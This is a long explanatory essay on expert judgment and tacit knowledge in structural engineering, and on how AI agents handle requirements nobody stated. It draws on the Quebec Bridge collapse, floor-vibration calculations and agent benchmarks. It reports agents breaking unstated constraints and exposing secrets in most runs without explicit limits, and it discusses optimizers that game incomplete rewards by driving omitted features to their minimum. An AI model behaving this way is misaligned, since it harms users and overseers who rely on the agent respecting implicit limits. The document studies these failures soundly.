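The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein mostly agreed about expert intuition when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that such intuition goes wrong, while Klein had largely studied experts whose intuition works. They describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern that supplies the answer.

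Reliable judgment requires an environment regular enough that the same signs usually precede the same results, and enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. An experienced fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions fairly well. A trader's feeling about a share price doesn't meet the first, because if public information could predict the price, the price would already reflect it.

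Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed this by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

People can't tell by introspection which of their intuitions are skilled, and confidence is a poor guide. A professional's reliability may also vary from task to task. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

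### What a standing building proves

Structural design meets the first condition quite well, because steel and concrete follow stable physical laws, but the feedback is much poorer. The structural engineer Allan Cousins argues in the blog post *The vicious circle of corroboration or pseudo-confirmation in science and engineering* that engineers take each building that stays up as evidence that they understand structures. But codes are so conservative that a designer who followed them could have "everything backwards" without causing a failure.

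The code lets the engineer use 150 kN of the concrete beam's nominal strength of 200 kN. Suppose the engineer has a mistaken idea about how the load spreads and calculates a demand of 140 kN, when the real demand is 180 kN. The beam will probably hold for decades. The engineer will use the same idea on the next job and may teach it to a junior colleague.

Readers of the post objected that earthquakes do give feedback, with damage ranging from cracked plasterboard to collapse. One recalled the 1994 Northridge earthquake, when welded steel joints cracked suddenly, though engineers had expected them to bend. Welders had left a steel strip, called a backing bar, in place behind the weld, and it concentrated the stress. Afterwards, the rules required them to remove it. But the same reader, who has a doctorate in civil engineering, could think of only one such surprise in his lifetime. Cousins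 adds that news of a failure often never reaches the original designer, and that cracks may come from poor workmanship or materials. The discussion contains experience and argument but no measurements of how well engineers understand their own designs.

These conditions imply that engineers' judgment should be better on some questions than on others. An engineer who draws a joint that nobody can build will probably hear from the contractor within weeks. The Oregon engineer who trusted the rafters to brace a beam had watched a yardstick stop a beam from buckling, so the feedback was immediate. The engineer who left out the snow drift at six storeys may never learn whether that was right unless someone goes up and measures the snow.

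Engineers can also arrange for feedback on their predictions. Kelly's *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise* reports that many of the designers' predictions of how far embankments would settle on a road project near Ballina were inaccurate. The builders measured the ground as they worked and adjusted the construction, which solved the problem at some cost. This approach, called the observational method, suits soil that settles over months but is much less useful for a beam that fails without warning.

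### The Quebec Bridge

The Quebec Bridge was to have the longest cantilever span in the world, and its consulting engineer was the eminent American bridge builder Theodore Cooper. In 1900 Cooper lengthened the main span from 488 to 549 metres. A longer span needs more steel and so weighs more, but Cooper did not require anyone to recalculate the weight, according to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*. He also allowed unusually high stresses in the steel. The design therefore had a smaller real safety margin, because it underestimated the load and overestimated the steel's capacity.

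Peter Szlapka of the Phoenix Bridge Company designed the members that later failed. Cooper, who had set the stress limits and changed the span, also checked and approved them. The error in the weight became known only after Norman McLure, Cooper's site inspector, raised the issue.

In mid-1907 some compression members began to bow. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* reports that Cooper and Phoenix at first thought the members had been bent before installation or struck during construction. McLure found no sign of impact and was convinced that they had bowed after installation. In one member the bow grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in two weeks. On 29 August, Cooper accepted that something was wrong and ordered work to stop. The bridge fell that evening, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Québec Bridge Disaster*.

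Structure magazine's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* reports that a Royal Commission blamed "errors in judgment" by Cooper and Szlapka, not a lack of common professional knowledge or neglect of duty. That verdict focuses more on the two men than on an arrangement in which work continued until one of them changed his mind.

Nobody had experience with compression members this large in a span this long, so Cooper could not have learned how they would behave from the bridges that made his reputation. The bowing was prompt feedback, and he explained it away. A second engineer might have made the same mistake about the members, because the ordinary rules for columns had not been tested at that scale. But it took no special judgment to find the weight error, and anyone who recalculated the weight for the new span would have found it.

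### When the client wants it cheaper

Pressure from the people who pay engineers can also distort their judgment. *Engineering Judgment and the Design That Got Away* (2004) argues that "overwhelming contractor pressure" to cut costs has spread inadequate designs through house-building in Florida, where houses have to resist hurricanes. Engineers accepted these designs even though engineering analysis gave conflicting results. The paper therefore questions how far an engineer should be able to substitute judgment for calculations or tests.

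This argument covers one industry in one state, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is elsewhere. But the mechanism is plausible. An engineer who overrides a calculation because of a sound physical insight and one who does so to keep a client can both call it engineering judgment, and the drawings will look the same. Christian accepts judgment only when it rests on "evaluated experience and a demonstrable chain of reasoning", which would help distinguish the two.

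Cousins also says that when clients choose engineers mainly on price, the low fees lead firms to hurry designs out and leave senior engineers little time to review junior engineers' work. That makes it less likely that anyone will correct mistaken ideas.

### The case for rules

An engineer can point to a code clause when a contractor wants a cheaper roof, and an inspector can use the clause to show that a design falls short. Proving that someone's judgment was poor is much harder.

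Rules are also consistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a simple formula that imitated their judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used the same evidence as its clinician but weighed it the same way every time. Baecher's *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023) cites similar research in which simple statistical models beat clinical judgment. These studies had many similar cases with known outcomes, which engineers designing unusual structures rarely have.

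Rules can also preserve a lesson after the people who learned it have left. Welders can follow the rule about backing bars without having heard of Northridge. At Ballina, a common test called the shear vane overstated the clay's strength, and a calculation based on it gave a capacity 33% too high. The engineer Laurits Bjerrum had published a correction for this test in 1972. Doherty and colleagues estimate that it would have lowered the result by about 20%, to within about 7% of the measured load.

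Without the correction, a rule requiring the shear vane would have made everyone wrong by the same amount. Consistent answers are still wrong if the rule is wrong, as the owners of the Robin Rigg wind farm discovered. Doherty and colleagues favour software that calculates a foundation's behaviour directly from soil measurements. One such program, for piles, needs engineering judgment only to decide whether the measurements suit the task, which is the same decision that the clauses in the Oregon cases left to the engineer.

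### Training an agent on experts' judgment

None of these studies tested an AI agent, but they are a warning to developers who want to train one on experts' decisions. A model that learned to reproduce the average entry at Ballina would predict about twice the footing's real capacity. Goldberg's formulas suggest that such a model might be more consistent than the people it copied, but it would keep any error that most of them shared. The average expert was nearly right about the embankment near Boston and badly wrong about the footing, and only the load tests showed which group was worth copying. Software reviewers also disagree with one another, so collecting more verdicts does not by itself show which are correct.

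One way to find out which expert judgments hold up is to score experts on questions whose answers are known and give more weight to those who do well. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 studies of this kind, with 516 experts and 6,508 assessments. Colson and Cooke (2017) report that weighting experts by performance worked better than weighting them equally when researchers used the same questions to set and test the weights. Researchers have debated whether this advantage carries over to new questions, which are mostly what an agent would face.

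Another way is to look for the signs behind a judgment. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests did, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, then turned the findings into a training program.

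The same approach could work for engineers, even when a decision itself will never be tested. Probably no one will find out whether leaving out the snow drift in Oregon was right, but an agent could test the senior engineer's reasoning about the wind in a simulation, and an engineer could test it in a wind tunnel. Either could also test the three-storey case, where the senior engineer's answer was "Maybe".

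## What agents do with requirements nobody stated

When Matthew Barner could not tell whether rafters spaced every 24 inches gave a beam enough support, he asked a senior engineer. An AI agent that finds a similar gap in its task specification can infer the answer from what it sees, look it up, ask someone, or continue without an answer. If it continues without one, its work may look the same as that of an agent that inferred correctly.

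A reader can quote an explicit requirement from the specification. An implicit requirement is unstated, but a competent practitioner would take it for granted. For example, a brief for a canopy might give the span and the snow load without mentioning that rain has to drain off. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote talk on software assurance, Shaw (2026) distinguishes between context that someone could infer from other information and context that nobody has documented and that people often cannot consciously state. An agent can therefore find evidence of some implicit requirements but not others.

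Most of the measurements come from software and everyday computer tasks. The main exception is a structural analysis task at a company that makes jet-engine components. None of the studies below counts all four responses.

### Inferring a requirement

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested agents on a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. Besides the obvious step of pairing and connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch on mono audio, because a stereo recording sends different sound to each ear, and centre the balance, which is set far to the right. It also has to restart the podcast, which pauses when the audio setting changes. The user mentions none of these extra steps, but the agent can discover them by checking the settings. In the run printed in the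 paper, the agent did so.

There are 205 such scenarios. A language model simulates the phone, following a script that fixes what each action returns. A second model checks the outcome against a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5%. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario, so it still met some of the criteria in many of the scenarios it failed.

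These pass rates don't measure how often agents miss implicit requirements in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. Companies have also released stronger models since. The way the agents failed is more informative. In 156 partly successful runs where the agent could have found the missing information, some agents acted without looking for it, such as by not checking the calendar for conflicts. Others switched on a feature but not the settings it depends on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. Longer reasoning improved GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points and did not help the other models, which suggests that agents often failed because they didn't look. An agent designing a roof would fail in the same way if it never opened the drawing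 of the taller building next door.

Newer models still miss unstated needs. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of model and agent software on 77 tasks such as planning trips and comparing products. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest pass rate, 54.55%. The benchmark scores each component of the work separately. Among four of the strongest combinations, 16.5% of components lost points because the work met the request but missed something else the user needed.

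In 7.5 of those 16.5 cases, the agent never looked into the matter. One user wanted a quick market check before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays. The agent noted that the property must be legally eligible but did not check whether local rules allow such rentals. In the other 9.0 cases, the agent came across the point but left it out of the delivered files or put it where the user would probably miss it. One agent used the official wage figures for software developers and found that they also include software testers, but did not mention this in its table or summary.

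Across all kinds of faults, most of the strong agents' deductions were only one point out of five. A language model that had agreed with human labels on 92 of 100 test cases sorted the deductions by cause. Sorting them by cause matters for engineering because a better search would not help when the agent has already found the problem. An engineer who reviews an agent's design needs a list of the agent's assumptions and doubts, such as the warning about undersized pipes in Schweidtmann's enlarged ammonia plant.

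### Asking or carrying on

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes information from tasks and records whether agents ask for it. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and writing reports from access logs. Each task has a complete version and six weaker ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context includes facts such as which data source to use, and the constraints limit what the agent may do.

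Five models each ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that manage an agent's tools and the information given to its model, for a total of 20,160 runs. The graders judged each run against the complete specification, including any parts the agent had not seen. Agents given the complete specification finished 77.0% of the tasks, and finished 76.5% while keeping to the constraints. The table shows the results for the weaker versions.

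| Problem with the specification | Asked for information | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
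| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents asked questions most often when the goal was missing, probably because they could not tell what to produce. Even then, they asked nothing in more than two thirds of the runs. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as many tasks as they did with the complete specification, but every finished run broke an unstated constraint. In the Oregon office, too, an unclear clause was easier to notice than a minimum that was too low.

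How far the agents were at fault is debatable. An agent cannot know about an approval rule that nobody mentions, so the zero in the last row partly measures how important the deleted text was. But some of the constraints protected secrets, which a careful person might have left alone without instructions. In a subset of runs with the model GLM-5.3 and the harness Codex, the agent exposed secrets or internal information in 134 of 141 runs without the constraints and in one of 141 with them. Huang and colleagues advise users to first state what the agent may do and which data it may access. In a structural brief, that would include an instruction such as "leave the existing foundation as it is".

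Nobody answered the agents' questions, so AM-Bench can only estimate what answers would have achieved. The estimate replaces the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task:

gain = share of runs that asked × (success with the complete specification − success without an answer)

Both success rates cover only the runs in which the agent asked a question. For missing goals, answering those questions would add 0.318 × (0.803 − 0.048), or about 24 percentage points, raising overall success from 12.5% to 36.6%. For missing constraints, it would add 0.049 × (0.648 − 0), or about 3 points. Each answer would have helped nearly as much as it did for missing goals, but agents asked in only 4.9% of runs, compared with 31.8%. The calculation assumes that every answer is complete and correct.

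Agents also stopped without asking. When the goal was missing, GLM-5.3 in Codex left 112 of 141 runs unfinished without breaking a constraint. It asked for information in 55 of those runs but not in the other 57.

The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked. Across the six weaker versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw. A company can therefore change how often its agents ask without retraining a model. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not let their agents ask questions, so their results neither support nor contradict AM-Bench on this point.

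### Jet-engine loads at GKN Aerospace

GKN Aerospace makes jet-engine components in Trollhättan, Sweden, including the turbine rear structure, a frame at the back of the engine. The engine manufacturer sends GKN the loads that act on this part, and GKN's engineers turn them into input files for a strength analysis. They follow a design practice, the company's written procedure for the job. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) gave this work to an agent. Pradas-Gómez works for GKN.

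The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a command-line program for agents. It could read the task description, the design practice, the files from the previous analysis and the instructions for GKN's own load-processing program. The model chose the steps and wrote a script to connect them, while established engineering programs did the engineering calculations.

A change to a neighbouring component had led the manufacturer to send new loads. They differed from the previous delivery in four ways:

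| What changed | Previous analysis | New analysis | Effect on an automated script written for the old files |
|---|---|---|---|
| File format | JSON | YAML | The script cannot read the file |
| Units | SI | Imperial | Wrong numbers without an error message |
| Names of the points where loads act | Port and starboard | Right and left | The strength analysis fails later |
| Correction to forces in the x direction | None | Multiply by 1.04 | Wrong numbers without an error message |

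Errors that go unnoticed are the dangerous ones. A force of 1,000 pounds is about 4,448 newtons, so a script that read the figure as newtons would use less than a quarter of the real load. Leaving out the correction to forces in the x direction would be harder to notice. If those forces accounted for all the load on a part and the uncorrected analysis put the part at 98% of its capacity, the correct figure would be about 102%.

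Two GKN engineers did the task with the agent. One was familiar with such tools, asked for a plan and approved the agent's seven proposed steps. The agent had identified all four changes while reading the files. It then wrote and ran the script, and produced six load files, a summary table and a comparison with the previous analysis, which the engineer checked at the end. The other engineer had not worked with agents before, so they asked for one step at a time and checked each result before moving on. Both engineers got the same output.

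The agent then did the task 10 times without any changes to its instructions or tools. To pass, a run had to match the first engineer's load summary, which a company expert had checked. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, also had to find that the script handled all four changes. All 10 runs passed, and the expert agreed with all the judge's verdicts.

This is good evidence that an agent can handle changes that would break an ordinary script. The task description explicitly required the 1.04 correction, but the agent found the other three changes in the input files without needing a separate rule for each.

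Ten passes still leave room for a fairly high failure rate. If an agent passes *k* independent runs in a row, the lowest reliability consistent with that result at 95% confidence is:

reliability = 0.05^(1/k)

Ten consecutive passes show about 74% reliability. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues calculate that it takes 29 to show 90% and 299 to show 99%. They consider 10 enough to start using an agent whose work an engineer still reviews. All 10 runs included the same four changes, so they do not show how the agent would handle a different one.

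The study also found that the design practice document left out some steps that GKN's experienced engineers had been doing from tacit knowledge. The team had to add these steps while developing and testing the agent. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues do not report how the agent performed with the original document, so the result does not show that it could have worked out the missing steps. They acknowledge that where knowledge is mostly tacit, "the agent has nothing to read".

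Finding the gaps was useful to GKN in itself. Experienced engineers fill them without noticing, so a procedure can stay incomplete for years while the work goes well. Preparing the document for an agent exposed what was missing, and new employees can now read it too.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues expect agents to take over work that requires dexterity with file formats and programs, but they think the engineer must still judge whether a result makes physical sense. The four changes mainly tested dexterity. None of them was a load that looked valid in the file but was physically implausible.

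### Coding agents and unwritten project knowledge

GKN's agent could look things up because someone had told it which procedure to follow. An agent that does not realize it lacks information has no reason to search for it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, argue that this lack of awareness is a major reason coding agents fail in specialized software projects.

An agent running the model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of the tasks it was given from KoCo-Bench, a benchmark built on 25 real projects. Automated tests graded its code. Giving the agent all the existing code that a correct solution depends on raised the score by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. Adding summaries of that code, which the agent had written after exploring the project, made little further difference.

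In one failure, an agent was working on a program that searches documents by turning text into lists of numbers and comparing them. The project wraps each search query in a standard template before converting it, and the stored passages need the same template to match well. The agent converted the passages without it. The code ran without errors but failed every test. The agent also left out a registration step that other parts of the program relied on. The log of its work contained no sign that it had looked for either convention or suspected that anything was missing.

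The claim that agents do not notice such gaps is based on this example and on the researchers' interpretation of other failures, and the researchers did not measure how often agents miss them. It is also debatable whether the knowledge was tacit. By Shaw's distinction, a careful programmer could have inferred at least this convention from other information, because the code for queries already used the template that the passages needed.

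PRAXIS recovers this kind of knowledge by giving the agent practice. It removes the body of an existing function and has the agent rewrite it from a description. It then runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. After up to three rounds of corrections, the agent writes short notes about what it had misunderstood. PRAXIS attaches the notes to the relevant code, and they appear automatically when an agent later opens that code. The practice functions were separate from the test tasks.

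With the notes, DeepSeek's share of solved tasks rose from 19.1% to 32.1%. GPT-5.5's rose from 16% to about 43%, but Qwen3.6-Plus's rose only from 26% to 27.5%. When an ordinary similarity search supplied the notes instead of the automatic system, DeepSeek solved 28.2% of the tasks, so delivering the notes at the right moment seems to matter. Two reviewers gave a sample of 75 notes an average truthfulness rating of 4.28 out of 5. Supplying the missing knowledge helped, but DeepSeek still left about two thirds of the tasks unsolved.

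An engineering firm could try something similar with its past projects by having an agent redesign a finished roof from the original brief and comparing the two designs. Tests quickly show which version of a program is wrong, but a difference between two roofs might be an error, a matter of taste or something the client wanted, and an engineer would have to work out which.

### Getting the missing knowledge to the agent

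The main remedies recover different things:

| Remedy | What it can recover | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting more | Steps and values that someone knows are missing | Things people do without noticing |
| Interviewing experts | Rules that experts can state when someone asks the right question | Knowledge they cannot put into words |
| Giving the reason with the rule | How to treat cases that the rule's author did not foresee | Rules whose reasons nobody remembers |
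| Having the agent ask | Facts and preferences specific to the job | Gaps that the agent does not notice |

Documentation suits stable procedures like GKN's, but somebody has to keep it up to date, and it leaves out signals that nobody has recorded. Shaw describes visiting a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The room gave the company less control than expected, because experienced operators had been catching problems early by walking around the plant and noticing a new smell, a changed sound or a whiff of oil. An agent connected to the control room would receive the same incomplete data.

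Interviews can uncover knowledge that experts would not have thought to write down. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Siemens with an agent that plots engineering simulation results. The team interviewed a simulation expert and a data visualization expert for 60 to 90 minutes each. One rule from the interviews was to check first whether an optimization had settled on a stable answer. Another was to draw settled quantities as solid lines and the others as dashed lines. The team wrote some rules as code and put others in the model's instructions.

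Twelve evaluators scored plots from five scenarios, including car batteries, an electric motor and a suspension arm. The agent's plots averaged 2.60 out of 3. Plots from a version without the experts' rules, which could still look up code examples and manuals, averaged 0.85. In two scenarios, that version put 14 quantities on one plot with a scale so large that the plot was useless. Two short interviews therefore improved the plots considerably, at least in the five scenarios that Ulan uulu and colleagues chose to present.

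These experts could state their rules directly, so the study does not show that interviews can recover knowledge people cannot put into words. The team went back for more visualization rules after seeing that the first plots were poor. Showing an expert a bad result may be a better way to find a missing rule than asking for all the rules at the start. Builders of expert systems also interviewed specialists, and their experience suggests that someone will have to keep the rules current.

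Interviews and documentation both require access to the people who have the knowledge. In June 2026, Ford said it had relied too heavily on AI for quality control and had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to fix the resulting problems (Cabili, 2026, *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails*). Ford vice president Charles Poon said the company had mistakenly expected that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had" would produce a high-quality product. Many of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge. Cabili does not report that Ford had dismissed them to replace them with AI.

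The returning engineers now train junior staff and have overhauled the AI tools to flag defects earlier. Stan (2026) reports in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* that Ford also reached first place in J.D. Power's quality ranking for the first time in 16 years. This is Ford's own account of its recovery, and the ranking doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the engineers rather than from other changes at the company.

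### Giving the reason with the rule

Knowing the reason for a rule can help an agent decide when it applies. Suppose a firm tells its agent to add 25% to office floor loads. Without a reason, the agent may keep it in the final design. If the firm explains that the allowance covers layout changes during early design, the agent can infer that it should keep the allowance only until the layout is final.

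Anthropic takes this approach with its own models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. The constitution replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A company writing instructions for an engineering agent could likewise explain the allowance for floor loads, for example, and simply forbid the agent to change a safety factor.

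None of the studies in this section tested whether agents follow a rule better when they are also told the reason for it, so the case for giving reasons rests mainly on argument. The reason also has to be correct, unlike parts of the Oregon engineer's story about the 160-foot height limit.

The reasons for a decision are hard to recover later. Shaw reports that several papers at a 2026 software architecture conference used AI to work out the design of programs from their code. The tools mostly found the parts of a program and how they interact, but mostly failed to find the ideas behind that structure. It is probably much easier to write down a reason when making the decision, while someone still remembers it.

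### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asks a question can learn things that no general document contains, such as whether this client would accept a deeper beam. But answering takes somebody's time, and the agent may have to wait. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter ruled out questions partly because people often use agents for background tasks and do not want interruptions. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues warn that constantly supervising agents is already exhausting some software engineers.

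AM-Bench offers indirect evidence on whether agents ask unnecessary questions. In the six weaker versions, 84% to 100% of the runs that asked a question failed without an answer, so few of the questions were clearly unnecessary. However, agents in NullClaw, the harness with the most questions, asked more often even when the specification was complete, at a rate about 6 percentage points above the average for the other harnesses, compared with 17 points when information was ambiguous or missing. Making an agent readier to ask may therefore lead it to ask some questions that the brief already answers.

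A simple calculation shows when a question is worth its cost. If *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* is the cost of a wrong guess and *c* is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when:

p × L > c

Suppose a question takes 10 minutes of an engineer's time. If a wrong guess would waste two eight-hour days, the agent should ask whenever the chance of being wrong is more than about 1%. If the engineer could correct the mistake in 20 minutes, the agent should ask only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. This assumes that the engineer knows the answer and that asking does not delay other work.

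However, the agent has to estimate *p*. If it does not notice a gap, it in effect treats *p* as zero and never asks, however large *L* is. A firm can partly reduce this problem by listing decisions the agent must always ask about, such as changing a client's crash rating or relying on an existing foundation. Engineers would have to answer some unnecessary questions, and somebody would still have to identify the right decisions to list.

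## Reward: what happens when an agent optimizes against the written rules

An engineer choosing a floor beam usually takes a standard size that is a little stiffer than the rules require and uses it across the whole floor. A program that searches for the cheapest beam that passes will choose one that just meets the limit, because extra stiffness takes more steel and earns no reward. Both beams comply, but the program has removed spare stiffness that may have served an unwritten purpose, such as keeping the floor from bouncing when people walk on it.

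### A floor beam at the limit

For example, a steel beam in an office floor might span 9 metres and carry a strip of floor 3 metres wide. The dead load, which is the permanent weight of the floor and its finishes, is 3.5 kilopascals, and the live load is 2.4 kilopascals. These come to 10.5 and 7.2 kilonewtons per metre of beam. The beam is non-composite, so the design calculation excludes any contribution from the concrete slab on top of it.

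Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Subsection 1604.3*, a floor beam may sag by at most 1/360 of its span under live load, here 25 millimetres. For an evenly loaded beam resting on two supports:

sag = 5 × w × L⁴ / (384 × E × I)

Here *w* is the load per unit length, *L* is the span and *E* is the stiffness of steel, 200 gigapascals. *I* is the second moment of area, which measures how well the cross-section's shape resists bending. A sag of exactly 25 millimetres requires an *I* of 123 million mm⁴. A section of ordinary structural steel with that *I* and a depth of about 350 millimetres also just passes the bending strength check with American load factors, so a search could stop there.

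The dead load makes the same beam sag by 25 × 10.5 / 7.2, or about 36 millimetres. That figure also gives the beam's natural frequency, the rate at which it bounces after a disturbance. The textbook formula is:

f = (π / 2) × √(g × E × I / (w × L⁴))

Substituting the sag formula turns the constants into (π / 2) × √(5 / 384), or about 0.18:

f = 0.18 × √(g / sag)

With *g* at 9,810 mm/s², the result is 2.95 hertz. Davis (2025), in *Natural Frequency Lower Limit for Floors*, confirms that *Design Guide 11*, the floor vibration guide of the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), uses this formula. The guide also includes the weight of the people and furniture likely to be present. Adding 0.4 kilopascals for these would lower the frequency to 2.8 hertz.

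Frequency rises only with the square root of stiffness, so a livelier floor is expensive to cure:

| Requirement that sets the beam's size | *I* (million mm⁴) | Sag under live load (mm) | Sag under dead load (mm) | Frequency (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-load sag of span/360 | 123 | 25.0 | 36.5 | 2.95 |
| The same limit with a 10% margin | 137 | 22.5 | 32.8 | 3.1 |
| Sag of span/240 under dead and live load together | 202 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 3.8 |
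| Frequency of 5 hertz | 353 | 8.7 | 12.7 | 5.0 |

People normally take 1.6 to 2.2 steps a second, and their footsteps also push at two, three and four times that rate. If one of these rates matches the floor's frequency, the vibration builds up. Davis gives the push as half the walker's weight at the basic step rate, a fifth at twice that rate and a twentieth at four times. A low-frequency floor therefore responds to the stronger pushes. If the floor's frequency is below 3 hertz, a group can also jump in time with it for fun, which is the main reason Davis recommends a minimum of 3 hertz.

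The guide's main test for an office is whether the peak acceleration from walking stays below 0.5% of gravity. Murray, Davis and Ungar (2018), in *Facts for Steel Buildings*, give the criterion as:

P × e^(−0.35 × f) / (β × W) ≤ 0.005

*P* is a force of 65 pounds (0.29 kilonewtons), β is the damping ratio and *W* is the effective weight of the part of the floor that moves. With a damping ratio of 0.03, a 3-hertz floor needs an effective weight of about 670 kilonewtons, or about 190 square metres of this floor. At 5 hertz, about 96 square metres is enough. When researchers tested the criterion on 105 real floor bays, it correctly classified 74 of the 76 that had drawn complaints and 28 of the 29 that had not.

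### The stiffness the calculation left out

The 2.95 hertz figure describes the bare steel, so an engineer using the guide would not stop there. Murray and colleagues explain that walking moves a floor so little that ordinary deck fasteners keep the slab and beam from slipping against each other. The slab therefore stiffens even a beam designed without it. With a typical 140-millimetre slab, the two together would be roughly four times as stiff as the beam alone, which would double the frequency to about 6 hertz. The girders supporting the beams also sag, which lowers the whole floor's frequency below that.

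The example floor would therefore probably be acceptable, because a simplifying assumption hides some margin. A search can use up that margin too. In a composite floor, steel studs tie the slab to the beam, so the designer can count the slab's contribution and choose a smaller beam.

Hanagan (2003), in AISC's *Floor Vibration Serviceability*, reports on a study that took the most economical floors meeting the strength rules and the span/360 limit and checked them for vibration from walking. With a 4.5-inch (114-millimetre) slab on a 2-inch steel deck, every non-composite floor was acceptable over the spans studied, while every composite floor was unacceptable. These results are calculated rather than based on tenants' complaints, but they show how a more efficient design can satisfy the same written limits and be worse to work in.

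### Whether the code requires the check

American codes give designers few numerical limits on floor vibration. ASCE's *Serviceability Considerations*, an appendix to the 2022 edition of ASCE 7, calls for "due regard" to vibration in large open floors without partitions, but the appendix is not mandatory. The 2024 International Building Code adopts AISC's steel specification by reference, according to Modern Steel Construction's *The IBC and AISC 303 Code of Standard Practice*. That specification requires designers to consider the effect of vibration on comfort but sets no numerical limit, so an agent could arguably satisfy it with a sentence in its report. Canada's building code does limit floor vibration, according to *Controlling Floor Vibration*, an article about houses from APA - The Engineered Wood Association.

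The Massachusetts table also limits the sag under dead and live load together to 1/240 of the span, or 37.5 millimetres. This beam would sag by 61.5 millimetres, so it would need 64% more stiffness to meet that limit. But in the International Building Code, a footnote to the same table lets designers of steel structures take the dead load as zero. S. K. Ghosh Associates, a firm that advises on building codes, traced the footnote to older American codes and found no strictly technical justification for it.

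### What happens to features the reward omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of what happens to the beam. In their model, a person values several features of the world, but the reward mentions only some of them. The model makes four main assumptions:

- More of any feature is better for the person.
- The features compete for limited resources, so once those run out, more of one means less of another.
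- Each feature has a lowest possible value.
- The agent keeps improving the reward until it is as high as it can be, or grows without limit.

If the optimization process settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded feature, and score higher, so the process would not have finished.

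Driving an omitted feature to its lowest value need not be a disaster, because that value may be acceptable. But a second theorem shows when optimization will end below any given level of overall value, however low, provided the minimum of at least one omitted feature is low enough. This holds for every incomplete reward of this kind if and only if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, the feasible states above any given level of value must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.

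Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so equal scores would be 5 each, for a total of 20. If no score can fall below zero, an agent rewarded only for revenue and engagement would raise those two to 7.07 each and cut the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, total value rises at first and falls later, so early results can make an incomplete reward look sound.

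In the beam example, the reward is the money saved on steel and the omitted feature is stiffness, which can fall no lower than the 123 million mm⁴ required by the deflection limit. A building code therefore limits the loss for the features it covers. The American rules set no such minimum for comfort underfoot.

Real designs do not always fit the theorem's assumptions. A stiffer beam both sags less and has a higher frequency, so the two goals do not compete, and the deflection limit incidentally gives comfort some protection. An agent with 40 trial designs may also stop well short of the optimum. The theorem describes where continued optimization leads, but does not estimate how far a particular agent will get.

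### Incomplete contracts

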